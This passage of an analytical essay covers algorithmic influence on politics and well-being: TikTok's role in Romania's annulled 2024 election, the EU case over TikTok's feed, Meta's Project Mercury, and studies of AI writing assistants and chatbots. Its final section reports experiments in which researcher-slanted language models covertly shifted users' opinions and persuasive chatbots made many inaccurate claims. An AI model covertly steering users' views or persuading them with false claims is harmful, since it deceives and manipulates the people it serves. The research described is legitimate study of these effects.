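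X's published code could not settle the matter. Efstratiou and colleagues note that the 2023 release contained labels for Democrats, Republicans and Musk himself, probably for testing and monitoring. According to Pixel Envy, as of November 2024 X had not updated the public code since July 2023, so it would not show any change to the live system around the endorsement. X's internal change logs would show whether engineers altered the ranking that week, and its records of tests on users could show the effect.

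## TikTok and Romania's annulled election

On December 6, 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election, partly because of the visibility one candidate had gained on TikTok. None of the accusations against X had such drastic consequences, although researchers had experimental evidence that X's feed changed political opinions. Nobody has comparable evidence about TikTok and the Romanian vote.

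The candidate was Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who opposed Western support for Ukraine. Polls put him at 1% three weeks before the vote, according to an article reposted by ChainCatcher. On November 24 he came first out of 13 candidates with 22.94% of the vote, surprising pollsters and the public, as Democracy Reporting International's *Manufactured Support* recounts. Elena Lasconi of the reformist party USR came second and was due to face him in a run-off on December 8.

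Within days, Romania's Supreme Council of National Defence announced that there had been outside interference, and officials declassified five partly redacted intelligence documents. The Constitutional Court annulled the result two days before the run-off. In March 2025 the authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun, and the pro-European Nicușor Dan won it in May.

### The Court's three grounds

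The presidency summarised the Court's reasons in November 2026, in a statement quoted in Vremea Nouă's *Replica lui Nicușor Dan la raportul AUR privind anularea alegerilor prezidențiale* (2026):

1. Undisclosed use of digital technology and social media algorithms, paid for with undisclosed money, gave one candidate a substantial advantage in online exposure.
2. Election advertising without the labels that the law requires also gave a candidate such an advantage.
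3. One candidate flagrantly broke campaign finance law by declaring no spending at all, despite considerable media exposure.

The first two grounds are claims about exposure, and the third is about money. None is a claim that anyone voted differently as a result. The investigative outlet VSquare points out that the Court did not address influence on the vote, because it considered unequal competition between the candidates sufficient reason to annul the result.

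Russia is also missing from the list, although many accounts treat it as the reason for the annulment. Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy*, for instance, describes the decision as based on a finding of foreign interference. Dan now rejects that description, saying that the election "was not annulled for Russian influence" but over undeclared campaign spending (Popescu, 2026, *VIDEO Nicușor Dan*).

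### Fake accounts and organised supporters

The best-documented claim is that somebody used fake engagement. In 2025 TikTok disclosed a network of 27,217 accounts that had worked through a seller of fake engagement. The accounts posted comments on a large scale to try to promote Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). TikTok also said it had removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians in 2024. The company can see technical links between accounts that outsiders cannot, and it has little reason to invent a network that makes its defences look weak.

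The timing is less clear. Romania Insider dates the network to December 2024, after the first round. If that is when TikTok removed the accounts, they may have been active before the vote. If it is when they started commenting, they cannot have helped Georgescu win the first round and may have had more to do with the December 1 parliamentary election, in which AUR was running.

Investigators also cannot tell from the accounts alone who paid for them, because a company that sells fake comments can sell them to a campaign, a wealthy admirer or a foreign government.

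Some of the coordination involved real supporters. After the vote, Reddit users posted screenshots from a Telegram group called "Propagatorcg". Alliance4Europe's *Georgescu's Unexpected Win* verified the group's activity and documented its administrators' advice on how to manipulate TikTok's algorithm by generating as much engagement as possible. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) found spikes in engagement on Telegram and TikTok before Georgescu's rise. Asking supporters to like and comment is ordinary campaigning, but it becomes deceptive when the accounts are fake or when organisers disguise a coordinated effort as spontaneous.

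### How coordinated engagement exploits a recommender

A recommender that ranks by predicted engagement typically shows a new video to a small audience first, then to more people if that audience responds well. Organised comments and likes make the first response look better than it is.

Suppose that every 100 views of a video lead the system to show it another 90 times. A video with 1,000 initial views will then reach a total of

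1,000 / (1 − 0.90) = 10,000 views

If organised comments raise the 90 to 98, the total becomes 1,000 / (1 − 0.98), or 50,000. A 9% increase in the response multiplies the audience by five. This is the reverse of Narayanan's simulation, in which a modest demotion cut a post's reach to a tenth.

The same effort can also achieve almost nothing. For a less popular video that gets 50 further views per 100, a 9% increase in that rate raises the total only from 2,000 to about 2,200. Real viewers may also swipe past the video, which lowers its score again, and the platform can ignore comments from accounts that look fake. The number of fake accounts is therefore a poor guide to how much they amplified the videos. TikTok could make a better estimate by comparing videos the network commented on with similar videos it didn't, but it does not appear to have published one.

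VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, concluded in early 2025 that somebody had manipulated TikTok's algorithm in Georgescu's favour. According to BTA's *French Report Looks into Manipulation of Social Media Algorithms*, the agency stressed how easy it is to force a topic into TikTok users' view. This account of the method is plausible, but it does not establish how much of Georgescu's audience came from manipulation and how much from people who simply liked his videos.

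Misclassification may have increased Georgescu's exposure too. According to documents described by VSquare, accounts linked to him posted openly political videos that TikTok's system labelled as entertainment, which let the videos circulate even on election day. TikTok had assured the electoral authority that it would remove some posts, but they stayed visible in other countries, where many Romanians vote. TikTok called the reports about the election misleading and said that most candidates had a presence on its platform.

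### Global Witness's feed tests

The campaign group Global Witness has tried to measure amplification directly by recording what TikTok shows to test accounts. In one test, the feed recommended between 4.6 and 14 times as much content for one candidate as for the other, according to apd.cat's *Romania annuls the first presidential round after detecting Russian cyberattacks* (2026). The article doesn't give the date of the test or the names of the candidates. A comparison of two candidates suggests a run-off campaign, so Global Witness probably ran the test after the first round on November 24. If so, it doesn't show what Romanians saw before that vote.

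A similar figure comes from Poland's 2025 presidential election. Brussels Signal (2025) reports that Global Witness's test accounts received five times as much content supporting the nationalist Karol Nawrocki as content supporting the centrist Rafał Trzaskowski.

Both ratios also depend on the baseline, because a candidate whose supporters post more videos will appear more often even in a neutral feed. A candidate who has just won a surprise victory will also attract more videos and more curiosity than his opponent. TikTok objected that the test that produced the ratio of 4.6 to 14 did not reflect how people use the app.

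### Influencers and the people who paid them

Undisclosed payments are the clearest evidence that viewers did not know someone was trying to influence them. BROD's *Undermining democracy* (2024), drawing on the declassified documents, describes paid political content that networks of influencers spread without proper disclosure. Viewers who mistook a paid endorsement for a spontaneous opinion would not have known it was part of a campaign.

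It is harder to establish who paid. At least one job offer appeared on a platform that connects influencers with advertisers, but Catalina Goanta of Utrecht University told Context that the organisation behind it was "completely nowhere to be found". Police later arrested Bogdan Peschir, a cryptocurrency businessman, and accused him of using his money and prestige to help Georgescu win. The Romanian outlet Snoop reported in December 2024 that tax officials had traced the funding of an influencer campaign that benefited Georgescu to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate.

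A foreign operation would be expected to hide its payments, but so would a domestic donor who wanted to avoid the campaign finance rules, so the secrecy is weak evidence of Russian involvement. It is much stronger evidence for the Court's third ground, since Georgescu had declared no spending.

### Russian direction and the secret evidence

The declassified documents blamed a "state actor", which Germany and the United States identified as Russia. Moscow denied this. Dan still accuses Russia, although he says the Court did not rely on the accusation. These positions are compatible, because Russia could have interfered even if the Court annulled the election for other reasons. In February 2026 he described the interference as part of a broad Russian campaign to destabilise European democracies, as quoted by Ernst (2026) in *US report accuses European Commission of interference in 2024 Romanian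 elections*.

The public has seen little evidence that connects the Russian state to particular accounts or payments. Intelligence agencies have good reasons to protect their sources, but the redactions prevent outsiders from judging how strong the case is. An intercepted order from Moscow would be close to proof, while a resemblance to earlier Russian campaigns would be much weaker evidence, because anyone can hire influencers or buy fake comments.

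In November 2026 the presidency acknowledged that the judges had lacked complete evidence when they annulled the vote, and that electoral law had gaps in protecting the right to a defence, according to Pușcaș (2026), in *Administrația Prezidențială răspunde raportului AUR privind anularea alegerilor din 2024*. It added that the ruling did not rest on foreign interference. A weak case against Russia would therefore not undermine the ruling, but the claim of unfair exposure matters more, and nobody has published a measurement of how much exposure Georgescu gained unfairly. Dan had promised his own report on the annulment about a year and a half earlier, but it had still not appeared by the second anniversary of the vote.

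### From views to votes

The most quoted figures about Georgescu's campaign are view counts, which range from 100 million in two months (BROD) to 1.4 billion in total (DFRLab). These presumably cover different videos and periods. About 9.4 million people voted, so that is roughly 11 and 149 views per voter. But views can also come from children, fake accounts, committed supporters watching repeatedly, or curious opponents.

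Even if the count were correct, the views could have had very different effects on the vote. The following scenarios all start from 100 million views, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Voters reached | Views per voter | Share who switched to Georgescu | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 20 | 1 in 800 | 6,250 |
| 5 million | 20 | 1 in 50 | 100,000 |
| 2 million | 50 | 1 in 5 | 400,000 |

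The rate in the first row is Kalla and Broockman's best guess for American general elections. It may be too low for this election, which was more like a primary because Georgescu had no party, few people knew him, and the field was crowded.

Georgescu received about 2.1 million votes, about 350,000 more than the third-placed candidate, Marcel Ciolacu. To miss the run-off, he would have had to lose at least 230,000 votes, and up to about 350,000 if none of them had gone to his two closest rivals. Only in the last scenario could the videos have gained him that many. But Lasconi beat Ciolacu to second place by fewer than 3,000 votes, so even in the first scenario the videos could have decided who faced Georgescu, if most of the voters he gained would otherwise have chosen Ciolacu.

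Georgescu's sudden rise in the polls, from 1% to almost 23%, does not show how much manipulation helped him. Early polls may have missed many of his supporters, which would make the apparent gain of two million voters in three weeks too large, and other voters may have decided late for reasons unrelated to TikTok. Some people also probably found his videos without any manipulation and liked what he said. The right comparison is therefore with an election in which he campaigned on TikTok without fake engagement or undisclosed payments, rather than one without TikTok. VSquare saw "no strong arguments" that social media alone had determined his victory.

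A study like the one by Eady and colleagues, who interviewed Twitter users before and after the 2016 American election, might have narrowed the range. It would have had to begin before the vote, when hardly anyone was paying attention to Georgescu.

### Two reports against the annulment

In February 2026, the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee published a preliminary report on European internet regulation. According to Ernst, it concluded that the European Union, not Russia, had interfered in Romania's elections. The committee relied on internal TikTok documents and cited the company's statement that it had found no evidence of the alleged campaign.

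That statement seems to conflict with TikTok's own disclosure of 27,217 accounts. Both could be true if the company found fake engagement but nothing that tied it to Georgescu's team or to the Russian state. TikTok's failure to find such a link is some evidence against one, because the company has the best data on the accounts, but it might not see payments made outside its platform.

AUR published a report in November 2026, which it says followed six months of parliamentary research. In AUR's *Comunicat de presă* (2026), Laura Gherasim, the member of parliament who coordinated the work, argues that the Court had no proof of fraud that could have changed the order of the candidates. The presidency replied that the report offered no new legal arguments. The Court and AUR apply different standards, since the Court considered unequal exposure sufficient while AUR wants proof of a changed outcome.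 AUR is right that nobody has provided such proof, but nobody has shown that the outcome was unaffected either, and how much proof an annulment should require is a separate question.

Both reports also allege covert influence in the other direction, and these claims are also about exposure. The House committee accused the European Commission of pressing platforms to remove content before elections. Gherasim claimed that officials had used a European rapid-response mechanism to block accounts and messages in the 2024 campaign, according to Mediafax's *AUR acuză Comisia Europeană de implicare în cenzurarea mesajelor electorale din România* (2026).

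Almost everyone in the dispute has something to gain. Dan owes his presidency to the rerun. VIGINUM's task is to detect foreign interference, and it studied Romania to prevent something similar in France. The House Republicans were campaigning against European internet regulation, and TikTok faces a possible fine. AUR, among others, benefited from the fake comments, and its leader, George Simion, used the House report to call for early elections. *Elena Lasconi, atac la Nicușor Dan* (Coșlea, 2026) reports that Lasconi also condemned the annulment. She was Georgescu's opponent, but the Court had also deprived her of a place in the run-off.

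The most credible statements are therefore those that went against the interests of whoever made them. The presidency gained nothing by acknowledging that the judges' evidence was incomplete, and TikTok gained little by disclosing a large network of fake accounts on its platform.

### The investigations in late 2026

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in December 2024, after Romanian authorities sent the Commission classified documents. In January 2026 it was still collecting evidence, and two Romanian members of the European Parliament called its response "unacceptably slow". The case was still open on October 8, 2026, when Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said TikTok risked a fine of up to 6% of its global turnover (DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026)). The Commission's separate finding on TikTok's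 recommender does not resolve this case.

The Commission's investigation concerns whether TikTok met its legal duty to limit risks to elections. The Commission could find that TikTok failed in this duty without establishing that any votes changed. Its evidence could still be valuable, because it can demand data from TikTok that journalists and most researchers cannot get. In September 2026, Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs a European Parliament committee on protecting democracy, called on the Commission to publish its findings, according to Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026).

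Romanian prosecutors have brought three cases against Georgescu, who denies wrongdoing. He is on trial for allegedly conspiring to stage violent protests after the annulment, and for allegedly promoting Romania's fascist leaders of the 1930s. *Former Romanian presidency frontrunner given house arrest pending trial* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that prosecutors also indicted him in November 2026 over an alleged €1.1 million fraud, and that a court moved him from custody to house arrest. As described there, none of the charges concerns TikTok, so a conviction would not show that anyone had manipulated its feed. The accusation against Peschir is more relevant because, if it comes to trial, prosecutors will have to show who received his money and what they did for it.

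## TikTok's feed and harmful rabbit holes

The European Commission has not finished its case over the Romanian election, but on November 6, 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act. This EU law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. The Commission's concern is mental health, whereas critics of YouTube had described a rabbit hole that radicalised viewers.

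According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos cover subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. In its view, TikTok neither properly assessed this risk nor took effective measures against it. These are failures of duty, so the Commission can establish them without proving that the feed made anyone ill.

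TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how its platform works, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). The company can inspect the evidence and respond before any final decision, which could bring the same maximum fine as in the Romanian case.

### What outsiders can check

Commission officials told journalists that they had obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, and had analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day", to examine the effect of repetition. They also concluded that TikTok's remedies don't work, because tapping "not interested"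 stops having an effect after a while, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and TikTok's automatic "dispersion" of similar videos is ineffective.

The officials are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. This is reasonable, because a company that knew how the test accounts behaved could recognise them and show them a more varied feed. But it means outsiders cannot tell how many accounts the investigators used, how long those accounts lingered on sad videos, or which videos counted as similar. The sample of 20,000 could represent hundreds of accounts or very few. One American teenager, whose account TikTok later reviewed, saw about 540 videos a day, and at that rate a single viewer would get through 20,000 in 37 days.

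The Commission could publish more without revealing how to spot its accounts, such as its classification of the videos and the share of sad videos shown to accounts that did and did not linger on them. Until it does, outsiders have to rely on other evidence for three separate claims: that the feed repeats what people linger on, that the controls fail to stop this, and that the repetition harms mental health.

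### Repetition and the controls

The evidence that the feed repeats what people watch is strong, partly because TikTok concedes much of it. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the company's 2025 risk assessment, in which TikTok accepts that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what users see, and that repeated viewing may affect their well-being even when every video complies with its rules. *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok’s addictive harms* (Amnesty International, 2026) cites Amnesty's own research on TikTok rabbit holes, most recently in France in October 2025. Amnesty is campaigning for enforcement, but on this point its findings agree with TikTok's account.

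Users may notice that their feed has become gloomy without realising that their own slow scrolling caused it. Sapiezynski explains in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, an audit of how much control users have, that TikTok starts by inferring their interests from signals such as how long they watch a video, whereas other platforms first ask them whom they want to follow. A test account that lingers on every sad video can show what happens to someone who watches that way, but not how many people end up with such a feed.

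The claim that the controls fail is plausible, but it depends more heavily on the secret tests. The Commission, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), says they fail because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's request to see less of something. Suppose that tapping "not interested" halves the weight the feed gives to dieting videos, and that each dieting video the user then finishes raises it by 10%. After seven such videos, the weight is almost back where it started (0.5 × 1.1⁷ = 0.97). The button would work at first and then seem to stop working, as the officials describe. The Commission therefore wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal and to rely more on what users say they want.

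Dispersion could fail in a similar way. A rule against showing two sad videos in a row would still allow every second video to be sad. TikTok's report does not state how much repetition its models allow. To support its claim that only a "medium" risk remains, TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, this evidence does not measure dispersion, which applies to videos that TikTok allows. The report also measures user controls by how many people adopt them.

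Older internal documents show why adoption is a poor measure of whether a control works. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that they became public in 2024 because Kentucky's attorney general had badly redacted a court complaint, and Kentucky Public Radio could copy and paste the hidden text. A judge then sealed the whole complaint. According to Michigan Public (2024), TikTok had tested a tool that prompted teenagers to stop after 60 minutes, and their daily use fell only from about 108.5 minutes to 107. Millions of people could turn on a tool like that and barely reduce their time on the app. A project manager had written that the aim was to improve public trust through media coverage, and added, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." The Commission tested different controls, but this is evidence that TikTok can measure how well its controls work and doesn't necessarily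 publish the results.

### Evidence of harm

The claim that the feed harms mental health has the weakest public evidence. Psychiatrists can judge which videos might hurt a vulnerable person, but classifying videos does not measure anyone's health. Comparing heavy and light viewers of sad videos would not show whether the videos cause depression either. Unhappy people may linger on such videos, and the feed will then show them more, so exposure and depression would be correlated even if the videos had no effect on mood.

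Random assignment solves this problem, but the published experiments tend to test something broader than repetition. Dimmery, Freelon and colleagues (2025) measured emotions in the experiments that paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 US election. People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, relative to the control group. This is three times the largest shift in Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, which measured the words people posted rather than their self-reported feelings. It is good evidence that using Facebook slightly worsened the average participant's mood in those weeks. But leaving a platform also removes arguments, news and time spent scrolling, so the result is of little help in judging how a run of sad videos on TikTok affects mood.

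A better test would keep people on TikTok and randomly vary only how much repetition the feed allows. TikTok has run a very similar experiment.

### The users without the safeguard

In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to break up streams of potentially harmful videos, but it left 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, on the old version. The test, which TikTok called a "backtest", ran for up to a year. Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, describes it from a confidential 2023 TikTok document that a court has sealed.

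The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York State. TikTok's system selected his account at random on January 25, 2022, and he died by suicide within a month. TikTok reviewed his account a year later, after journalists had asked about teenagers' safety. According to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*, the company examined the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks. About 73% (roughly 390 a day) had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but complied with TikTok's rules, and almost 10% (roughly 50 a day) broke them. TikTok's reviewers wrote that its strategies against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design".

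This is strong evidence of what the feed showed one boy. It cannot establish that the videos caused his death, or how many of them the safeguard would have kept from him, because nobody can observe what would have happened to him with the safeguard. The whole group could provide much better evidence. TikTok chose its members at random, so they should have resembled other users in age, mood and viewing habits, and a later difference between the groups would reflect the safeguard. TikTok had not disclosed the group, so users' expectations are unlikely to have affected the results.

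The group was large enough to detect extremely small effects. When two groups have different sizes, n₁ and n₂, the minimum detectable effect in standard deviations is about

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where 2.8 is the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 behind Lehr's rule. The table applies this to the real test and to some alternatives. The third row assumes that 1% of users were already watching a lot of sad videos before the test began.

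| Comparison | People without the safeguard | Minimum detectable effect (s.d.) |
|---|---|---|
| All users, 10% without the safeguard | 15 million | 0.0008 |
| All users, 1% without the safeguard | 1.8 million | 0.002 |
| Only users who already watched many sad videos, 10% without the safeguard | 150,000 | 0.008 |
| A survey of 10,000 people from each group | 10,000 | 0.04 |

The third row matters because the experiments with YouTube-style recommendations could not detect effects confined to a few vulnerable viewers. TikTok could have compared these viewers directly and surveyed some of them about their mood.

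Nothing in the published accounts indicates that it did either. The document describes the size of the group as "a delicate balance" between keeping users safe and being able to detect a change in how many people opened the app each day. TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed would make people use the app less. In a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked the company for the complete results, including how much the safeguard had reduced exposure to repetitive content.

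Those results would also help resolve a tension between two accusations against TikTok. The senators assume the safeguard, dispersion, would have interrupted the stream of videos Nasca saw, while the Commission says TikTok's dispersion is ineffective. Withholding dispersion could have greatly increased people's exposure to harmful material only if dispersion worked at least somewhat. Both accusations could still be right, since the American system of 2022 may have differed from the European one of 2026, and a measure can help without helping enough to satisfy the law.

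### The ethical charge

The two senators called the decision to withhold the safeguard "depraved". They accepted that companies commonly test whether a feature works, but objected that TikTok had included minors and seemed to be measuring how much safety would hurt its business. TikTok says the test was routine and that it has since refined its methods.

Meyer's argument for testing a change on some users first applies best when nobody knows whether the change will help. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* suggests that TikTok already expected the safeguard to work, since the company gave it to 90% of users. The split alone is fairly weak evidence, because companies often keep a small group on the old version after any launch. TikTok's choice to measure engagement is more damaging to the company. Doubt about whether a safeguard protects people can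 justify a control group, but wanting to know whether it reduces engagement is a poor reason to leave children without it.

A former leader in TikTok's trust and safety team told Bloomberg that the group was too large and that TikTok should have excluded minors and suicide videos. TikTok's own reviewers recommended limiting the test to under 1% of users and seven days. The table suggests that TikTok would have lost little by doing this, since even with a group of 1.8 million it could detect a change in engagement of 0.002 standard deviations. But a week is too short to detect slow harm to mental health. The test that would give the best evidence of such harm is also the hardest to justify, because it would leave many people exposed for months. TikTok could have reduced this problem by giving the safeguard immediately to minors and users already watching such videos, then introducing it to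 everyone else in random order over several weeks.

In May 2023, two months after the review, TikTok told Congress in writing that it did not believe its platform had caused users to take their own lives. The review of Nasca's account does not disprove that. But TikTok did not mention the backtest, so Congress had no way of knowing that a large randomised comparison existed.

### Project Mercury

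Meta also had experimental evidence about mental health that it did not publish. The evidence became public in November 2025 through unredacted filings in a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta and other social media companies. Morris's *Allegations against Meta* says the research, called Project Mercury, began in 2019 and was meant to cover well-being, polarisation and news habits. The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025) reported that Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen to test the effects of deactivating Facebook and Instagram.

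People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely and comparing themselves less with others, according to an internal Meta document quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). In court filings, school districts allege that Meta then called off further research and internally blamed the findings on the "existing media narrative" about the company.

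Legal Reader reports a fuller version of this explanation from Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone. He said the study was a pilot and its result reflected participants' existing beliefs, since people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. The plaintiffs dispute this.

Stone's objection is serious because nobody can leave Facebook without noticing. Someone who has read for years that social media causes depression may expect to feel better after a week away, and report feeling better for that reason. Meta could check this by comparing participants who held that belief beforehand with those who did not. If expectations explain all of the improvement, the second group should show none. This weakness is also a reason to run a better study, and TikTok's backtest shows that a platform can change a feed without telling users which version they have.

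The later results from Dimmery and colleagues make the direction of the Mercury finding more believable. Their control group also deactivated, but only for a week, so the two groups' expectations may have differed less. Meta researchers took part in that work, so the company did not suppress all unfavourable evidence on the subject. The size of the Mercury effect is unclear because the sentence quoted from the internal document doesn't include the number of participants or how much better they felt. Lawyers suing Meta also selected that sentence. Its wording would fit an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations or one ten times as large.

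## AI writing assistants and chatbots

Feeds and search engines select and order what other people have written, while an AI assistant writes the text itself. In experiments, assistants that researchers had slanted changed people's opinions within minutes, mostly without their noticing. There is much less evidence on whether the assistants people use every day have a slant, and hardly any on whether such a slant has changed their users' opinions.

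### Autocomplete with a slant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an autocomplete assistant that the researchers had configured to argue for one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. Their answers in a later survey shifted in the same direction.

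Members of the same team, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, then ran two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both designs. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. A control group wrote without help. A second group had autocomplete from the language model GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. The suggestions were about 24 words long, and participants could accept them by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing but had no autocomplete.

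In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

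People who used the slanted assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. In the second experiment they also moved away from their earlier answers, while the control group did not. If opinions on such a scale have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which is plausible, the shift is about 0.4 standard deviations. That is twenty times the largest effect in Facebook's emotion experiment and more than three times the shift that X's algorithm produced in seven weeks.

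The comparison makes the writing assistant look more influential than it may be, because the researchers surveyed people immediately after they finished writing. Nobody knows whether the shift lasted, or whether months of slanted suggestions would strengthen it. The researchers also built the slant into the assistant themselves, as Epstein did with his imitation search engine, so the result does not show that any commercial autocomplete is slanted this way.

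The static list of arguments had a weaker effect than the autocomplete, which suggests that people were not simply learning new facts. But the autocomplete group may also have given the arguments more attention, because it saw them repeatedly while deciding what to write, whereas the other group read them once beforehand. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism, but listed three candidates. People may adjust their stated opinion to fit what they have just written, infer their opinion from it, or simply have the assistant's arguments fresh in their minds. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people stop searching their memories for ideas and start evaluating and elaborating on the ones the assistant offers, which is compatible with all three.

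### Who noticed, and why warnings failed

About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Most also rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them. The remaining quarter may not have noticed the slant either, since they could have found the suggestions unreasonable for other reasons.

Some of the people who saw nothing wrong must have been mistaken. If only the other quarter of participants had changed their minds, each would have had to move almost two points on a five-point scale to produce the average shift. This is better evidence of unawareness than most studies of feeds provide, because the researchers used the same experiment to measure both the shift and the participants' belief that there was none.

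Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted no suggestions. Williams-Ceci takes this as a sign that seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift opinions. The evidence for that is weaker than for the main result, because these participants were not a random group. Someone who already favoured testing and had plenty to say about it might have ignored the suggestions and typed their own arguments, and would then look like someone the assistant had persuaded.

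In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the slant before they started writing and others straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. Warnings about personalised political advertisements failed in a similar way, so a standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is unlikely to offer much protection. The finding is imprecise, though. If the 1,097 participants were split equally between a control group and three groups that used the assistant with an early warning, a late warning or no warning, each group had about 270 people. Lehr's rule then gives a minimum detectable difference of 0.24 standard deviations. An experiment of that size would have detected a warning that removed the whole effect, but could easily have missed one that halved it. The earlier survey would have improved the precision somewhat.

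Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to flip an election. That figure is about right for 2016, when Trump won the state by roughly 44,000 votes, so about 22,000 switched votes would have reversed the result there. But the experiments measured opinions on policies, and a half-point shift in views on fracking may not change anyone's vote.

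The potential audience is large. Naaman notes in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that Gmail now offers to write entire emails. People who read AI-assisted text may be affected too. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI help changes what readers take a writer's opinions to be.

### Chatbots told to persuade

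Two studies from December 2025 measured a more direct kind of influence, in which a chatbot argues with someone. In one, published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one candidate in a national election. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports the results on a scale from 0 to 100. About two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate shifted by about 10 points.

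Americans may have moved less because they had already heard so much about Trump, just as voters in India moved less than Americans reading about an Australian election. Even so, 3.9 points is about four times the effect of the campaign advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

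A shift of 3.9 points changes which candidate someone prefers only if they were already near the middle of the scale, so it does not mean that 3.9% of people switched candidates. Someone who moves from 20 to 24, for example, still prefers the same candidate. If 5% of Trump's supporters were within 3.9 points of the middle, and two thirds of the shift faded before election day, fewer than 2% of them would vote differently.

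In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes chatbots persuasive by having 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues. The preprint reports 76,977 participants across three studies, but a summary of the published version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, gives 42,357, presumably because many people took part more than once. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

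The researchers also estimated how far opinions would move if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions.

| | Average setup | Most persuasive setup |
|---|---|---|
| Shift among all participants (percentage points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Shift among those who disagreed at first | 15.2 | 26.5 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
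| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.6 |

The last row is the product of the two above it. A person talking to the most persuasive setup would hear roughly seven times as many false or misleading claims as with the average one. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended on the number of claims, and models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-wing ones in all three countries.

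Personalising arguments to the listener increased persuasion by only 0.43 percentage points, in line with earlier evidence that tailored political messages rarely beat the best general one. Conversation helped much more. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear advantage for interaction, but Hackenburg and colleagues had a far larger sample, so they could detect smaller differences.

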